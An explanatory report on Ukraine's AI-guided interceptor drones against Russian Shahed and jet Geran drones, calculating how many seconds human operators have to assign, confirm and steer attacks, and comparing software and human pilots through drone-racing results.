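# AI-guided interceptor drones and the seconds left for human decisions

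## What interceptor drones do and where the human decides

An interceptor drone is an unmanned aircraft that destroys another aircraft, usually a drone, by ramming it or exploding beside it. Ukraine launches thousands of them against Russian reconnaissance drones, which circle near the front line and send back pictures, and attack drones, which fly to a target on the ground and explode there. The best-known attack drone is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group, describes it as roughly 3.5 metres long and close to 200 kilograms, with a piston engine that turns a propeller at the rear. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2, and has added related jet-powered models, the Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5.

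A pilot can fly an interceptor by hand from launch to impact, watching the video from its camera. Software can also find the target in the video, track it, and steer the last stretch. As targets get faster and radio links fail, software does more of the work, and it becomes less clear which decisions a person still makes and when.

### Why cheap interceptors appeared

Ukrainian forces first recovered the wreckage of a Shahed-136 in September 2022, according to *From Shahed to Geran* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Launches rose steeply from September 2024 in the Ukrainian Air Force data that CSIS (2025) examined. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026) reports that Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. Many of these are decoys. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment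 Against Ukraine* (2026) lists 5,131 launches that month, of which only 3,065 were classed as strike drones. Defenders still respond to decoys because they can rarely risk ignoring them.

Anti-aircraft missiles can stop such drones, but there are far too few of them. A Patriot interceptor missile costs more than $3 million, Just Security reports, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, made about 600 of the most advanced type in 2025. Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. Helicopter crews and machine-gun teams on trucks shoot down only a small share of the drones. A Sting, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs about $2,500, so the price of one Patriot missile would buy about 1,200 of them.

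The price of the target matters more than the price of the missile. Analysts estimate that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* (2026). A defender who uses four Stings to stop one Shahed therefore spends at most half as much as the attacker. This comparison leaves out the cost of the radars, vehicles and trained crews that an interceptor needs to work. Interceptor drones are also only a partial substitute for Patriot missiles, because Patriots can stop ballistic missiles and the drones cannot. The best argument for the cheap drones is that they save scarce missiles for the targets that need them.

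Crews improvised the first interceptors, in 2024 and earlier, from ordinary FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through video goggles. A specialist at the Serhii Prytula Charity Foundation, which buys equipment for the army, recalled in Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) that these drones rammed Russian reconnaissance drones or set off a charge beside them. Purpose-built designs followed, and in the spring of 2025 Wild Hornets published film of a Sting interceptor bringing down a Shahed attack drone. By January 2026 Ukraine was producing around 1,000 interceptors a day, according to President Zelenskyy. Just Security reports that interceptors brought down 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region in February. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in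 March than in February.

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Wreckage of the Geran-3 first turned up in Ukraine in June 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda, *The jet threat*, 2026). Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU), the military intelligence service, judges that its successor, the Geran-4, began as a countermeasure to interceptors (online.ua, *DIU published data on the Russian jet drone "Geran-4"*, 2026). Harasym and colleagues found that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. From June, the share of drones that Ukraine brought down fell. An Air Force spokesman said that propeller drones still outnumbered jets overall in August, although jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some raids (Rozouvan, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, 2026).

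### One engagement, from radar to impact

An engagement starts when the defenders detect a target and ends when the interceptor hits it, misses it or breaks off. Ukrainska Pravda describes a crew of three or four. The pilot flies the interceptor, and the navigator tracks the target and helps the pilot find it. A technician prepares the drone for launch, and an engineer fits the warhead. But a crew of two set the Ukrainian record in March 2026, downing 23 Shaheds in one night.

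Crews take up their positions before the attack drones enter Ukrainian airspace. Detection relies mainly on three-coordinate radars, which measure a target's height, direction and distance at ranges of tens of kilometres. These radars can miss low-flying drones. Serhii "Varshava", who commands an interception company in the Darknode battalion, told Ukrainska Pravda that Shaheds flying at 100 metres can arrive almost overhead without appearing on radar, because trees and hills hide them.

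The next step is identification. Varshava says the radar picture reveals a jet drone at once, which gives the crew time to prepare for a fast target. The picture doesn't show whether a Shahed is carrying an air-to-air missile, as a few do.

Data from dozens of radars flow into situation centres, where representatives of the different units sit together and decide which weapon to use against each target. The target then goes to a crew. Each crew works in its own zone and is tied to one fixed radar.

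Launch time depends on the aircraft. A multicopter, which takes off vertically on several rotors, can launch within a minute of reaching its pad. A fixed-wing interceptor needs about 15 minutes of preparation, and its catapult needs about another 15 minutes before the next launch. Crews therefore usually send multicopters against a group of Shaheds. They use fixed-wing interceptors, which can stay up for more than an hour, to hunt reconnaissance drones.

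As the interceptor flies towards the target, the radar follows both aircraft, and the navigator and pilot try to get the interceptor to the target before its battery runs down or the target disappears from the radar screen. Terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the flight, starts once the interceptor's own sensor can see the target. The pilot aims for the warhead in the Shahed's nose so that it explodes in the air, because a Shahed that is only knocked off course may fall and explode on the ground. Some Shaheds now carry a rear-facing camera and swerve when an interceptor approaches from behind.

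Calling off an attack late is much harder with a multicopter interceptor than with a fixed-wing one. The charge in a fixed-wing interceptor goes off on the operator's command, so a pilot who finds no target can bring the aircraft home, and one unit flew the same aircraft 50 times. A multicopter rarely has enough battery for a second attempt, and landing it with explosives on board is dangerous.

### How fast the targets fly

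Most public speed figures for the jet drones come from DIU, which examines crashed and captured specimens, and they mix cruising speed with maximum speed. Cruising speed determines how long the defenders have along most of the route, while the drones may reach their maximum for only a short stretch. DIU said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence shows Russian jet drone components* (2025) that the Geran-3 reaches its top speed mainly in defended areas and in the final descent. On long routes, jet drones slow to the pace of ordinary Shaheds to save fuel, and interceptors can catch them there. Against cities near the front, they can fly fast most of the way.

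The only figure for the Geran-3's cruising speed is an estimate by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio warfare, which 112.ua reported. *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives DIU's maximum speed for the Geran-4. ArmyInform's *Intelligence reveals characteristics and component base of Russia's new Geran-5 UAV* (2026) has DIU's data on the first Geran-5, and NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026) has its data on a shorter version, the K5-K.

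| Target | Cruising speed | Claimed maximum | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | about 185 km/h | 250 km/h | Cruising: Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, June 2026. Maximum: Ukrainska Pravda, about May 2026 |
| Geran-3 | 290–330 km/h | 370 km/h | Cruising: 112.ua, undated. Maximum: Ukrainska Pravda, September 2025 |
| Geran-4 | no figure; manoeuvres at 300–400 km/h | 500 km/h | Manoeuvres: online.ua, May 2026. Maximum: Rozouvan, May 2026 |
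| Geran-5, first version | 450–600 km/h | 600 km/h | Cruising: ArmyInform, January 2026. Maximum: Ukrainska Pravda, about May 2026 |
| Geran-5, K5-K | over 450 km/h | 1,000 km/h, in the final dive | NV, November 2026 |

Two of these entries are uncertain. CSIS gives the Geran-3 a top speed of 300 miles per hour (about 480 km/h), far above DIU's figure. DIU says the K5-K's cruising speed "rose" to over 450 km/h, but in January it listed the first Geran-5 at 450 to 600 km/h. It may have since lowered its estimate for the older version.

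Interceptors span a similar range of speeds. Fixed-wing types fly at up to 160–180 km/h, slower than a cruising Geran-2. Multicopters reach 350 or even 400 km/h. The company Skyfall designed the P1-SUN JetKiller against the Geran-3 and Geran-4. Its own figures, reported in *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV* (Rozouvan, 2026), give the drone a top speed of 370 km/h, a range of 30 kilometres and a flight time of 15 minutes. Faster interceptors are on the way. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, speaks of interceptors above 450 km/h, and a deputy commander of the Air Force claims that Ukraine already has drones capable of 700 km/h.

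The chase depends on closing speed, the rate at which the distance between the two aircraft shrinks. An interceptor flying at 350 km/h closes on a Geran-2 flying at 185 km/h at 165 km/h from behind and 535 km/h head-on. It can't catch a Geran-4 flying at full speed from behind, so it has to get in front of it. On the night of 8 November 2026, defences shot down or suppressed 81 of 105 jet Shaheds, or 77 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent of the other drones, according to Air Force figures reported by NV. These figures cover only one night and include every kind of defence from missiles to jamming, but the lower rate for jet Shaheds is what one would expect.

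### Five ways of sharing the work

Ukrainska Pravda reports that developers want more autonomy because human reactions may be too slow at high speeds, and because a crew that does less per drone can handle more drones at once. Five arrangements are possible, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by the last human act that an attack requires.

In a fully piloted engagement, a person steers the interceptor until the end. Their last action is to move the controls, or to send the detonation command if the warhead needs one.

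In an operator-confirmed engagement, software finds the target and holds a lock, meaning it keeps tracking that one object. The drone makes its final attack only when a person orders it to. Ukrainian manufacturers are working towards automating nearly everything before that order, with drones that take off, reach a target and identify it on their own, then attack on command.

In a one-click engagement, a person selects the target before or at launch, and software carries out the interception with no further human action required. The person chooses using what they can see at that moment, which may be only a radar track. If the software later mistakenly locks onto a friendly aircraft, a bird or background clutter, the design doesn't require anyone to notice.

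Under supervised autonomy, software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. Attacks do not need the supervisor's approval, so they go ahead if the supervisor is busy with another screen. The last human action required comes much earlier, when somebody switches the system on for a certain area and time. Autonomy without supervision also starts when somebody switches the system on, but nobody can intervene after that.

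A human supervisor can veto a drone's attack only while the radio link works, so supervised autonomy can become full autonomy in flight. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that a receiver can no longer pick it out. It can cut the link between pilot and drone or stop a satellite-navigation receiver from working. Spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one that the receiver accepts as genuine, so the drone may work out a wrong position and give no sign that anything has failed. If jamming cuts the link, a drone that waits for confirmation won't attack, but one under supervised autonomy may carry on.

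Some commanders are in no hurry to automate interception. Varshava wants enough crews to cover the main approaches, and an interceptor that works in all weather, before anyone discusses automation. For now, his battalion is expanding with piloted drones.

The five arrangements are also relevant to a standard that diplomats, lawyers and campaigners call meaningful human control. It requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. These groups disagree about how much is enough, and whether a person must approve each attack or may set limits in advance. A confirmation button may give someone very little control if they have only half a second to press it.

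### What kinds of evidence exist

Calculations from speeds and distances can set an upper limit on the time a person has to decide, but any error in the published speeds carries over into the result. Flight experiments measure how software and pilots perform under known conditions, usually without an enemy trying to interfere. Laboratory studies of people who supervise automation can compare groups and isolate causes, but the volunteers' mistakes don't kill anyone. Accident inquiries draw on logs and witnesses and often give the best account of how a person and a machine failed together, but they examine only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often such failures occur. Legal texts establish what states must do, but not whether crews do it.

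Combat reports come closest to real conditions but are the hardest to check. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports more than 35,000 hits on Shahed-type drones between January and late October, each with a video verified by Brave1. That is better documentation than most wartime claims have, but Brave1 also runs the marketplace that lists interceptors for sale, so it has an interest in the results. A video of a hit also doesn't show how many interceptors missed before it, or whether a pilot or software flew the last seconds. There is no obvious total for calculating the share of Shahed-type drones that were hit. Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026) puts Russian launches from January to October at no fewer than 57,549, but that figure includes other long-range drones and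 decoys, and a drone that jamming sends into an empty field may never be filmed.

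## How many seconds an engagement leaves

A decision window runs from when a person could first make a decision to when that decision no longer matters. An interceptor engagement has three such windows. The first opens when radar detects the target, and during it people assign a weapon and authorise the attack. The second opens when the interceptor's own camera first shows the target, so that someone can confirm it is the right one. The third covers the steering in the last seconds. Whether humans are too slow depends on the decision, because the first window can last minutes, while steering may need a correction within tenths of a second.

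The calculations below combine published speeds with assumed distances. They treat the target as flying straight at a constant speed and leave out the time that messages and video take to arrive. Real crews will usually have less time than calculated here.

### Assigning and authorising

Suppose radar detects a drone 20 km from an interceptor crew and the drone flies straight towards them. A Geran-2 flying at 185 km/h covers 51.4 metres per second, so it reaches them in about 389 seconds (20,000 ÷ 51.4). A jet drone flying at 500 km/h covers 138.9 metres per second and reaches them in 144 seconds.

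The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. A multicopter takes about a minute to launch, and then it has to fly to the meeting point. If the crew wants to hit the target at least 3 km away, an interceptor flying at 350 km/h needs another 31 seconds to get there. The target covers 17 km between detection and the meeting point, which gives:

time to decide = (17,000 m ÷ target speed) − 60 s − 31 s

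For the Geran-2 this is about 331 − 91, or 240 seconds. For the jet drone only about 32 seconds remain. Later detection shortens the time further:

| Target speed | Detected at 20 km | Detected at 15 km | Detected at 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 240 s | 143 s | 45 s |
| 300 km/h | 113 s | 53 s | none (7 s too late) |
| 400 km/h | 62 s | 17 s | none (28 s too late) |
| 500 km/h | 32 s | none (4 s too late) | none (40 s too late) |

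The 400 km/h row is probably the most relevant for jet drones. A spokesperson for the manufacturer Skyfall told Janes (2026) that the drones' top speed on radar averages about 400 km/h, although they can't sustain it for the whole flight.

Doubling a target's speed cuts the time to decide by more than half, because launching the interceptor and flying it to the target take the same time regardless of the target's speed. The manufacturer Firebolt Engineering claims in *Firebolt Engineering’s jet interceptor destroys Shahed-class target in combat conditions* (2026) that drones flying more than twice as fast leave the military almost half as much time to detect, identify and decide. An interceptor crew has less time than that. If the target is detected at 20 km, doubling its speed from 185 to 370 km/h cuts the time to decide from 240 seconds to 75, less than a third as long.

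Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, warns in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) that a delay of several dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h. Such a target covers 4.2 to 5.8 km in 30 seconds.

Even a slow drone can leave too little time for an interception if it flies low. If a radar antenna is 5 metres above the ground and a row of 20-metre trees stands 500 metres in front of it, the radar can detect only drones above a line that rises 15 metres in every 500. A drone at a height of 100 metres stays below that line until it is about 3.2 km away. It then arrives in 62 seconds at 185 km/h or 23 seconds at 500 km/h, while launching the interceptor alone takes a minute. Varshava, the interception commander, described this problem with low Shaheds. The same trees would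 hide a drone at 2,000 metres only while it was more than 50 km away.

Some jet variants fly at altitudes of 5 to 6 km, according to The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026). Even an interceptor that could climb straight up at 350 km/h would need 51 seconds to reach 5 km.

A crew can learn of a target from the wider radar network before its own radar detects it. If the network tracks a jet drone flying at 500 km/h from a launch site 200 km away, the crew gets 24 minutes' notice. Cities near the front get much less, because the whole flight may last only a few minutes, as Ukrainska Pravda reports. Early warning is also less useful when the drone changes course. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, says in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* (2026) that operators can alter the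 route and altitude of jet drones in flight. A crew that received its target ten minutes earlier may therefore be in the wrong place.

Early warning matters most for fixed-wing interceptors, which take 15 minutes to prepare. In that time a Geran-2 flies 46 km and a jet drone at 500 km/h flies 125 km, so detecting either at 20 km is too late unless the interceptor is already prepared or flying.

Weapons with a shorter launch sequence leave more time for approval. 24 Канал's *Считанные секунды до выстрела* (2026) describes a Ukrainian crew with a Rapid Ranger, a vehicle-mounted British missile launcher. The crew can see targets up to 15 km away and hit them at more than 7 km. The operator locks onto the target and clears the attack with the command post before firing. A drone at 500 km/h takes about 58 seconds to fly the 8 km between those two distances. That is enough for a short radio exchange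 if the crew spots the drone at full range and the command post answers at once.

### Confirming the target

Once the interceptor's camera shows the target, the time left depends on closing speed:

time to impact = distance at first sight ÷ closing speed

The table assumes first sight at 800 metres.

| Meeting | Closing speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 350 km/h interceptor chasing a 185 km/h target | 165 km/h | 17 s |
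| 450 km/h interceptor chasing a 185 km/h target | 265 km/h | 11 s |
| 350 km/h interceptor meeting a 185 km/h target head-on | 535 km/h | 5.4 s |
| 250 km/h interceptor meeting a 400 km/h target head-on | 650 km/h | 4.4 s |
| 320 km/h interceptor meeting a 600 km/h target head-on | 920 km/h | 3.1 s |

The direction of approach affects the time left more than the type of drone does. A head-on engagement with an old propeller-driven Shahed leaves only a second more than one with a jet at 400 km/h.

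Faster interceptors also have a mixed effect on decision time. Raising the interceptor's speed from 350 to 450 km/h saves 7 seconds on the flight to a meeting point 3 km away, giving the crew that much longer to decide whether to attack. In a chase after a Geran-2, the same increase leaves nearly 7 fewer seconds for confirmation.

A person has even less time than this, because an aircraft is visible as a speck before it can be recognised. On an assumed camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, an object 3 metres across covers about two pixels at 800 metres and ten at 200 metres. If a person needs the ten-pixel image, 4.4 seconds remain in the chase at 350 km/h and 1.1 seconds in the head-on meeting at 650 km/h. A better lens would help, but it would usually narrow the view.

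An order to break off also has to arrive early enough for the interceptor to move clear. An interceptor that has to move 5 metres sideways to avoid a collision, and can accelerate in that direction at 10 metres per second squared, needs one second to do it. In the 4.4-second meeting, the order therefore has to reach the interceptor within 3.4 seconds of first sight.

Crews would therefore prefer to approach from behind, but an interceptor slower than its target cannot catch it that way. The Kyiv Independent met an operator with the call sign Gendalf, whose interceptors reach about 320 km/h. An interceptor at that speed chasing a jet at 600 km/h falls 78 metres further behind every second.

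A small speed advantage is hardly better. "Ramzes", who commands an anti-drone squadron, gives the example of an interceptor at 310 km/h chasing a drone at 300 km/h in Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones* (2026). A chase that started in Kharkiv region, he says, would end somewhere in Cherkasy region, except that the battery would run out first. His point holds even for a short gap. The distance an interceptor has to fly is:

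distance flown = starting gap × interceptor speed ÷ (interceptor speed − target speed)

The interceptor in his example needs six minutes to close a gap of just 1 km, and it flies 31 km in that time. That distance is slightly more than the 30 km range that Skyfall states for its JetKiller. Defence Blog's working rule is that an interceptor should be at least 25 per cent faster than its target. At 375 km/h against the same drone, an interceptor would close the gap in 48 seconds after flying 5 km.

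This explains the interest in head-on attacks. Brave1 had six companies working on them by September, according to LB.ua's *Дикі Шершні заявили про збиття 10 реактивних Гераней-5 новим перехоплювачем Sting S* (2026). A slow interceptor can hit a faster drone this way if it gets into the drone's path in time. But it has only one chance, because by the time it turns round after a miss, it is behind a target it can't catch.

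### Steering in the last seconds

Two ships will collide if they keep seeing each other in the same compass direction while the distance between them shrinks. Sailors use this rule to avoid accidents. Missiles and many interceptor drones can use the same rule to hit their targets, a method called proportional navigation.

The interceptor steers by the direction of a straight line from itself to the target. If the line keeps the same direction as it gets shorter, the interceptor is on a collision course and needn't turn. If the line rotates to the left, the interceptor turns left, and it turns harder the faster the line rotates. Once the rotation stops, the interceptor is back on a collision course. It therefore flies towards where the target will be without being given the target's heading. A pilot who keeps the nose pointed at the target instead follows a curve that ends behind it, and a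 slower aircraft loses the resulting tail chase.

Ukrainian machine gunners face a similar problem, since they have to aim ahead of a moving drone. One of them, Volodymyr, told The Kyiv Independent that firing is easy but the calculation is hard. Unlike a bullet, an interceptor can correct its course in flight, but the error is difficult to see early. Suppose an interceptor closing head-on at 650 km/h will miss by 10 metres. At 800 metres, the line to the target rotates by only 0.16 degrees per second. At 200 metres it rotates by 2.6 degrees per second, much easier to notice, but the aircraft pass each other 1.1 seconds later.

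Delay is harmful when the target turns. If a drone starts turning with a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, roughly that of a falling object, and the interceptor doesn't respond for 0.2 seconds, the drone moves 0.2 metres sideways and gains a sideways speed of 2 metres per second in that time. If the interceptor then matches the turn but doesn't correct the speed difference for another second, the error grows by 2 metres to 2.2 metres. If the interceptor doesn't respond for the full 1.2 seconds and the drone keeps turning, the error is 7.2 metres.

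This error is sideways, separate from the distance the aircraft close during the delay. At a closing speed of 650 km/h they close 36 metres in 0.2 seconds, but those 36 metres cause no miss if the aircraft are already on a collision course and the target flies straight.

A higher closing speed leaves less time to correct an error. To remove an error of 2.2 metres in one second, the interceptor has to accelerate sideways at 4.4 metres per second squared. With half a second left it needs 17.6, and with a quarter of a second left about 70, or seven times the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft may be unable to make a correction that would have been gentle a second earlier.

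A human pilot adds reaction time to the delays of the camera, the radio link and the aircraft. The next section describes flight experiments that measured this reaction time. Marc Lange, who tests such aircraft, considers manual steering hopeless in a head-on meeting at 650 km/h, the case in the table above. In his summary of an interview with the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he compares it to flying a shoebox into half a square metre.

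Cherevashenko's account in The Straits Times contradicts the strongest version of this view. He says that both automated guidance and manually piloted drones have already achieved head-on interceptions. He gives no number of attempts, so his statement shows that people can sometimes do it, but not how often they fail. Speed is a problem for the aircraft as well as the pilot. Two sources told Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried, that many new interceptors were hard to control in a July test at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and that some crashed.

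### The fall from sixty seconds to six

Katola (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster, jet-powered drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Ten days earlier, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported the same two numbers, citing *The Times*, in *Реактивные БПЛА рф делают мобильные группы ПВО Украины малоэффективными* (2026).

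Mobile fire groups, which are gun crews on trucks, have about 60 seconds to destroy an ordinary Shahed, while a jet-powered one is in view for about six, according to soldiers cited by Kyrylo Sazonov, a serviceman and political scientist, in 24 Канал's *Чому реактивні дрони не збивають на кордоні* (2026). This second-hand estimate fits what crews near Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent. Volodymyr, a crew member, has five seconds to fire at a target, and some targets cross the area covered by a crew with shoulder-fired missiles in 20 seconds.

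Speed alone can't explain why the gunners' time fell tenfold, from 60 seconds to six, because a drone at 500 km/h is only 2.7 times as fast as one at 185 km/h. The slower drone covers 3.1 km in 60 seconds and the faster one covers 0.8 km in six, so the stretch of flight in which the gunners can act must have shrunk as well.

Flying higher would shorten the time a drone spends within a gun's reach. If a gun can reach 2 km in any direction, a drone that passes directly overhead at 500 metres stays within reach for 3.9 km, or 75 seconds at 185 km/h. A jet drone at 1,900 metres stays within reach for only 1.2 km, or 9 seconds at 500 km/h. With jets, crews also lose the warning sound of a propeller engine. A missile operator told The Kyiv Independent that by the time crews hear a jet drone, it can be almost on top of them.

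The six seconds measure something different from the 4.4 seconds of a head-on interception, although the numbers are similar. A gun crew has to find the drone, aim and fire while it passes, whereas an interceptor crew can launch towards a radar track long before anyone sees the target. Gun crews also get radar warning. Volodymyr's group receives the direction, altitude and distance of an approaching target, and its command post issues the orders. The six-second figure is therefore a poor guide to how long anyone has to authorise an attack.

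### How many targets one person can handle

The sums so far give each operator a single drone. In a raid, the number of targets matters as much as their speed. If a person needs a fixed time for each target and deals with them one after another, then:

targets per person = time available ÷ time needed per target

If assigning and approving one target takes 10 seconds, one person can handle 24 drones that are detected together at 20 km and fly at 185 km/h, because that speed leaves 240 seconds for decisions. At 500 km/h, the same person has 32 seconds and can handle three. An air defence officer described to The Kyiv Independent a hypothetical attack by 15 drones from all directions. If all 15 were jet drones flying at 500 km/h and appeared at once, the defenders would need five people just to assign and approve targets.

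Each interceptor crew covers one zone, so drones that arrive together over one zone can overwhelm the crew there while others have nothing to do. National averages don't show this problem. Ukrainska Pravda reported an attack with 1,560 drones over 36 hours, an average of one every 83 seconds for the whole country. Ukraine has more than a thousand trained interceptor crews, according to The Straits Times, so the average load looks light.

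Confirmation limits even more how many interceptors one person can handle. If each camera image needs 3 seconds of attention, one person could in theory check five tail chases that reach first sight at the same moment, because each leaves about 17 seconds. Head-on meetings leave 4.4 seconds, enough to check only one. A second interceptor would strike or have to break off before the person had finished checking its image.

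Automatic steering frees the pilot from having to fly each interceptor until impact. A pilot who spends 90 seconds on each flight can complete at most 40 an hour. Someone who spends 10 seconds selecting each target and leaves the rest to software could start up to 360. Studies of human supervisors, discussed later, give reasons to doubt that this person would still choose carefully after the first fifty.

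### Does fast steering require automatic target selection?

A person can select the target minutes before software takes over the steering for the last seconds. That people are too slow to steer in those seconds therefore doesn't mean software must also choose the target.

Existing systems divide the work this way. *Next-generation interceptors* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that automates 95 per cent of the interception cycle. An operator tracks the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. Software then guides the drone, identifies the enemy aircraft and attacks it. The percentage is a poor guide to how much control people keep, because the remaining 5 per cent includes the choice of target.

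In *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*, Zoria (2026) reports that the Zirka interceptor's vision software detects the target, tracks it and guides the drone, while the crew mostly manages the closing speed. Closing speed determines how long the second window lasts, so a crew that slows a tail chase has more time to look.

The inference becomes valid when the first window also closes. The calculations above show three ways this can happen. Radar may detect the target too late, as with a low drone behind trees or a jet first seen at 10 km. Launch and flight may use up the remaining time. Or too many targets may arrive together for anyone to approve them one by one.

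Saienko expects this pressure to continue until automation becomes a requirement. He makes a good case for automating detection and classification, which would leave people more time to decide. His argument is weaker as a reason to drop human approval, because defenders can also lengthen the window. Keeping an interceptor in the air saves the minute needed for launch. For a drone at 500 km/h detected at 15 km, that turns a shortfall of 4 seconds into 56 seconds for a decision, if the interceptor is as close as the crew. More radars and higher antennas would also help. These measures require money and equipment that a commander under attack may not have, but in that case the size of the defence is the limit, rather than human reflexes.

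Under supervised autonomy, commanders can decide before the targets appear. But they are then deciding about a category of objects, and nobody has to judge the particular aircraft that the drone will hit.

The time for confirming the target on camera is harder to extend. It starts with the camera's first view, so more radar warning doesn't lengthen it, and slowing down helps only when the interceptor is fast enough to chase the target. In a head-on meeting at 650 km/h, an operator who approved a radar track a minute earlier has 3.4 seconds to notice that the camera shows something else and call off the attack.

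## What flight experiments show about software and human pilots

Drone racing offers the cleanest comparison of software and human pilots, because both fly the same timed course. But race gates stand still in known positions. Researchers have also begun to fly autonomous interceptors against moving targets, which is closer to real interception, but these studies tend to compare programs with each other rather than with human pilots.

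### The delay between seeing and steering

A skilled pilot's steering lags behind their eyes by about a fifth of a second. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, measured this lag in 21 experienced racing pilots. The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and flew figure-of-eight courses of ten gates in a simulator that professionals use for training. The researchers recorded where each pilot looked and the direction in which their commands pushed the drone. They then shifted one record in time until it best matched the other, and found that the drone's thrust followed the pilot's gaze by about 220 milliseconds.

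The delay in a real interception is probably longer. The simulator had no radio link to slow the video, and the pilots knew the course. On average they first looked at a gate 1.5 seconds, or 16 metres, before reaching it, so they could plan the turn. A pilot chasing a target gets no such notice when it swerves. The researchers note that 220 milliseconds is consistent with simple reaction tests, so it's a fair estimate for a pilot who notices the swerve at once. Noticing that a speck on a video screen has changed course may take much longer.

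This lag is close to the 0.2 seconds in the earlier example of a turning target. It does little harm early in a long chase, when the pilot has time to correct the error, but it does a great deal of harm in the last second.

Even on a familiar course, the pilots hit something in 410 of 1,277 valid laps, usually a gate. Before a collision, they had typically looked at the gate later than on clean laps. Interceptor pilots face a worse version of this problem, because a target met head-on may become recognisable only about a second before impact.

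### Races against champions

The winning drone at the first autonomous drone racing competition, in 2016, got through 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field. In 2019 human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks. That year the aerospace company Lockheed Martin sponsored a contest for autonomous drones with a $1 million prize, and the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew its course by hand in six seconds.

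That changed in 2022 with an autonomous drone called Swift. Its developers trained its software largely in simulation, using a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning, and added data from real flights. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced it against three human champions, two of whom had won world titles in international leagues (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Swift won several races against each of them. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Swift also set the fastest time on the track, with peak speeds of around 22 metres per second (79 km/h).

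Swift flew in a controlled indoor setting, and its developers had trained part of its vision system with motion capture, in which cameras around a hall measure a drone's position precisely. Other autonomous drones at a Zurich event in 2022 used motion capture during flight and flew laps much faster than expert pilots. Motion capture can't be set up over Kharkiv, so those lap times are weak evidence about interception.

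The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 did not allow outside help of this kind. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and its own motion sensors, and the teams could not measure the track precisely. The course had 11 square gates with 1.5-metre-wide openings, in a hall about 100 by 30 metres, and included a dive through two stacked gates. Software and human pilots first competed separately, and the best of each then met in a knockout over two laps.

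A drone from Delft University of Technology won all three of its races, each against a human world champion, and reached 28 metres per second (102 km/h) on the track. The margins are hard to judge because the results list no times for its opponents in these races. The drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, but has no listed time for the final. The closest available comparison is with the fastest human time in the knockout, 19.14 seconds, which was set in a different heat and was about 2.5 seconds slower than the drone's best.

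*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final in January 2026. Kim won the last race after the drone hit a gate and didn't recover, according to the organisers' statement carried by Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, and the Delft team was second at 12.832.

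Three races in one year and one long final in the next are too few to rank software against human pilots, but they suggest that the best racing software can fly faster than human champions and still crash often enough to lose to them. Occasional crashes are also more likely to affect the result of a best-of-nine match than that of a single knockout race, which may explain part of the difference between the two years.

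### Speed at the cost of reliability

Part of the Delft drone's advantage came from its software controlling the motors directly. A human racing pilot moves two sticks, and a stabilising program turns those movements into motor speeds. Near full power that program becomes unpredictable, which limits how hard anyone can push the aircraft. Bahnam and colleagues replaced it with a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules) that sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

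Comparing the software's one command every 2 milliseconds with a human lag of 220 milliseconds overstates the software's advantage, because the 2 milliseconds cover only the interval between commands. To respond to something new, the software also has to take a picture and find the gate in it, and the Delft camera took a picture every 11 milliseconds. Software can still make many small corrections in the time a person needs for one, and it makes them equally fast on every lap.

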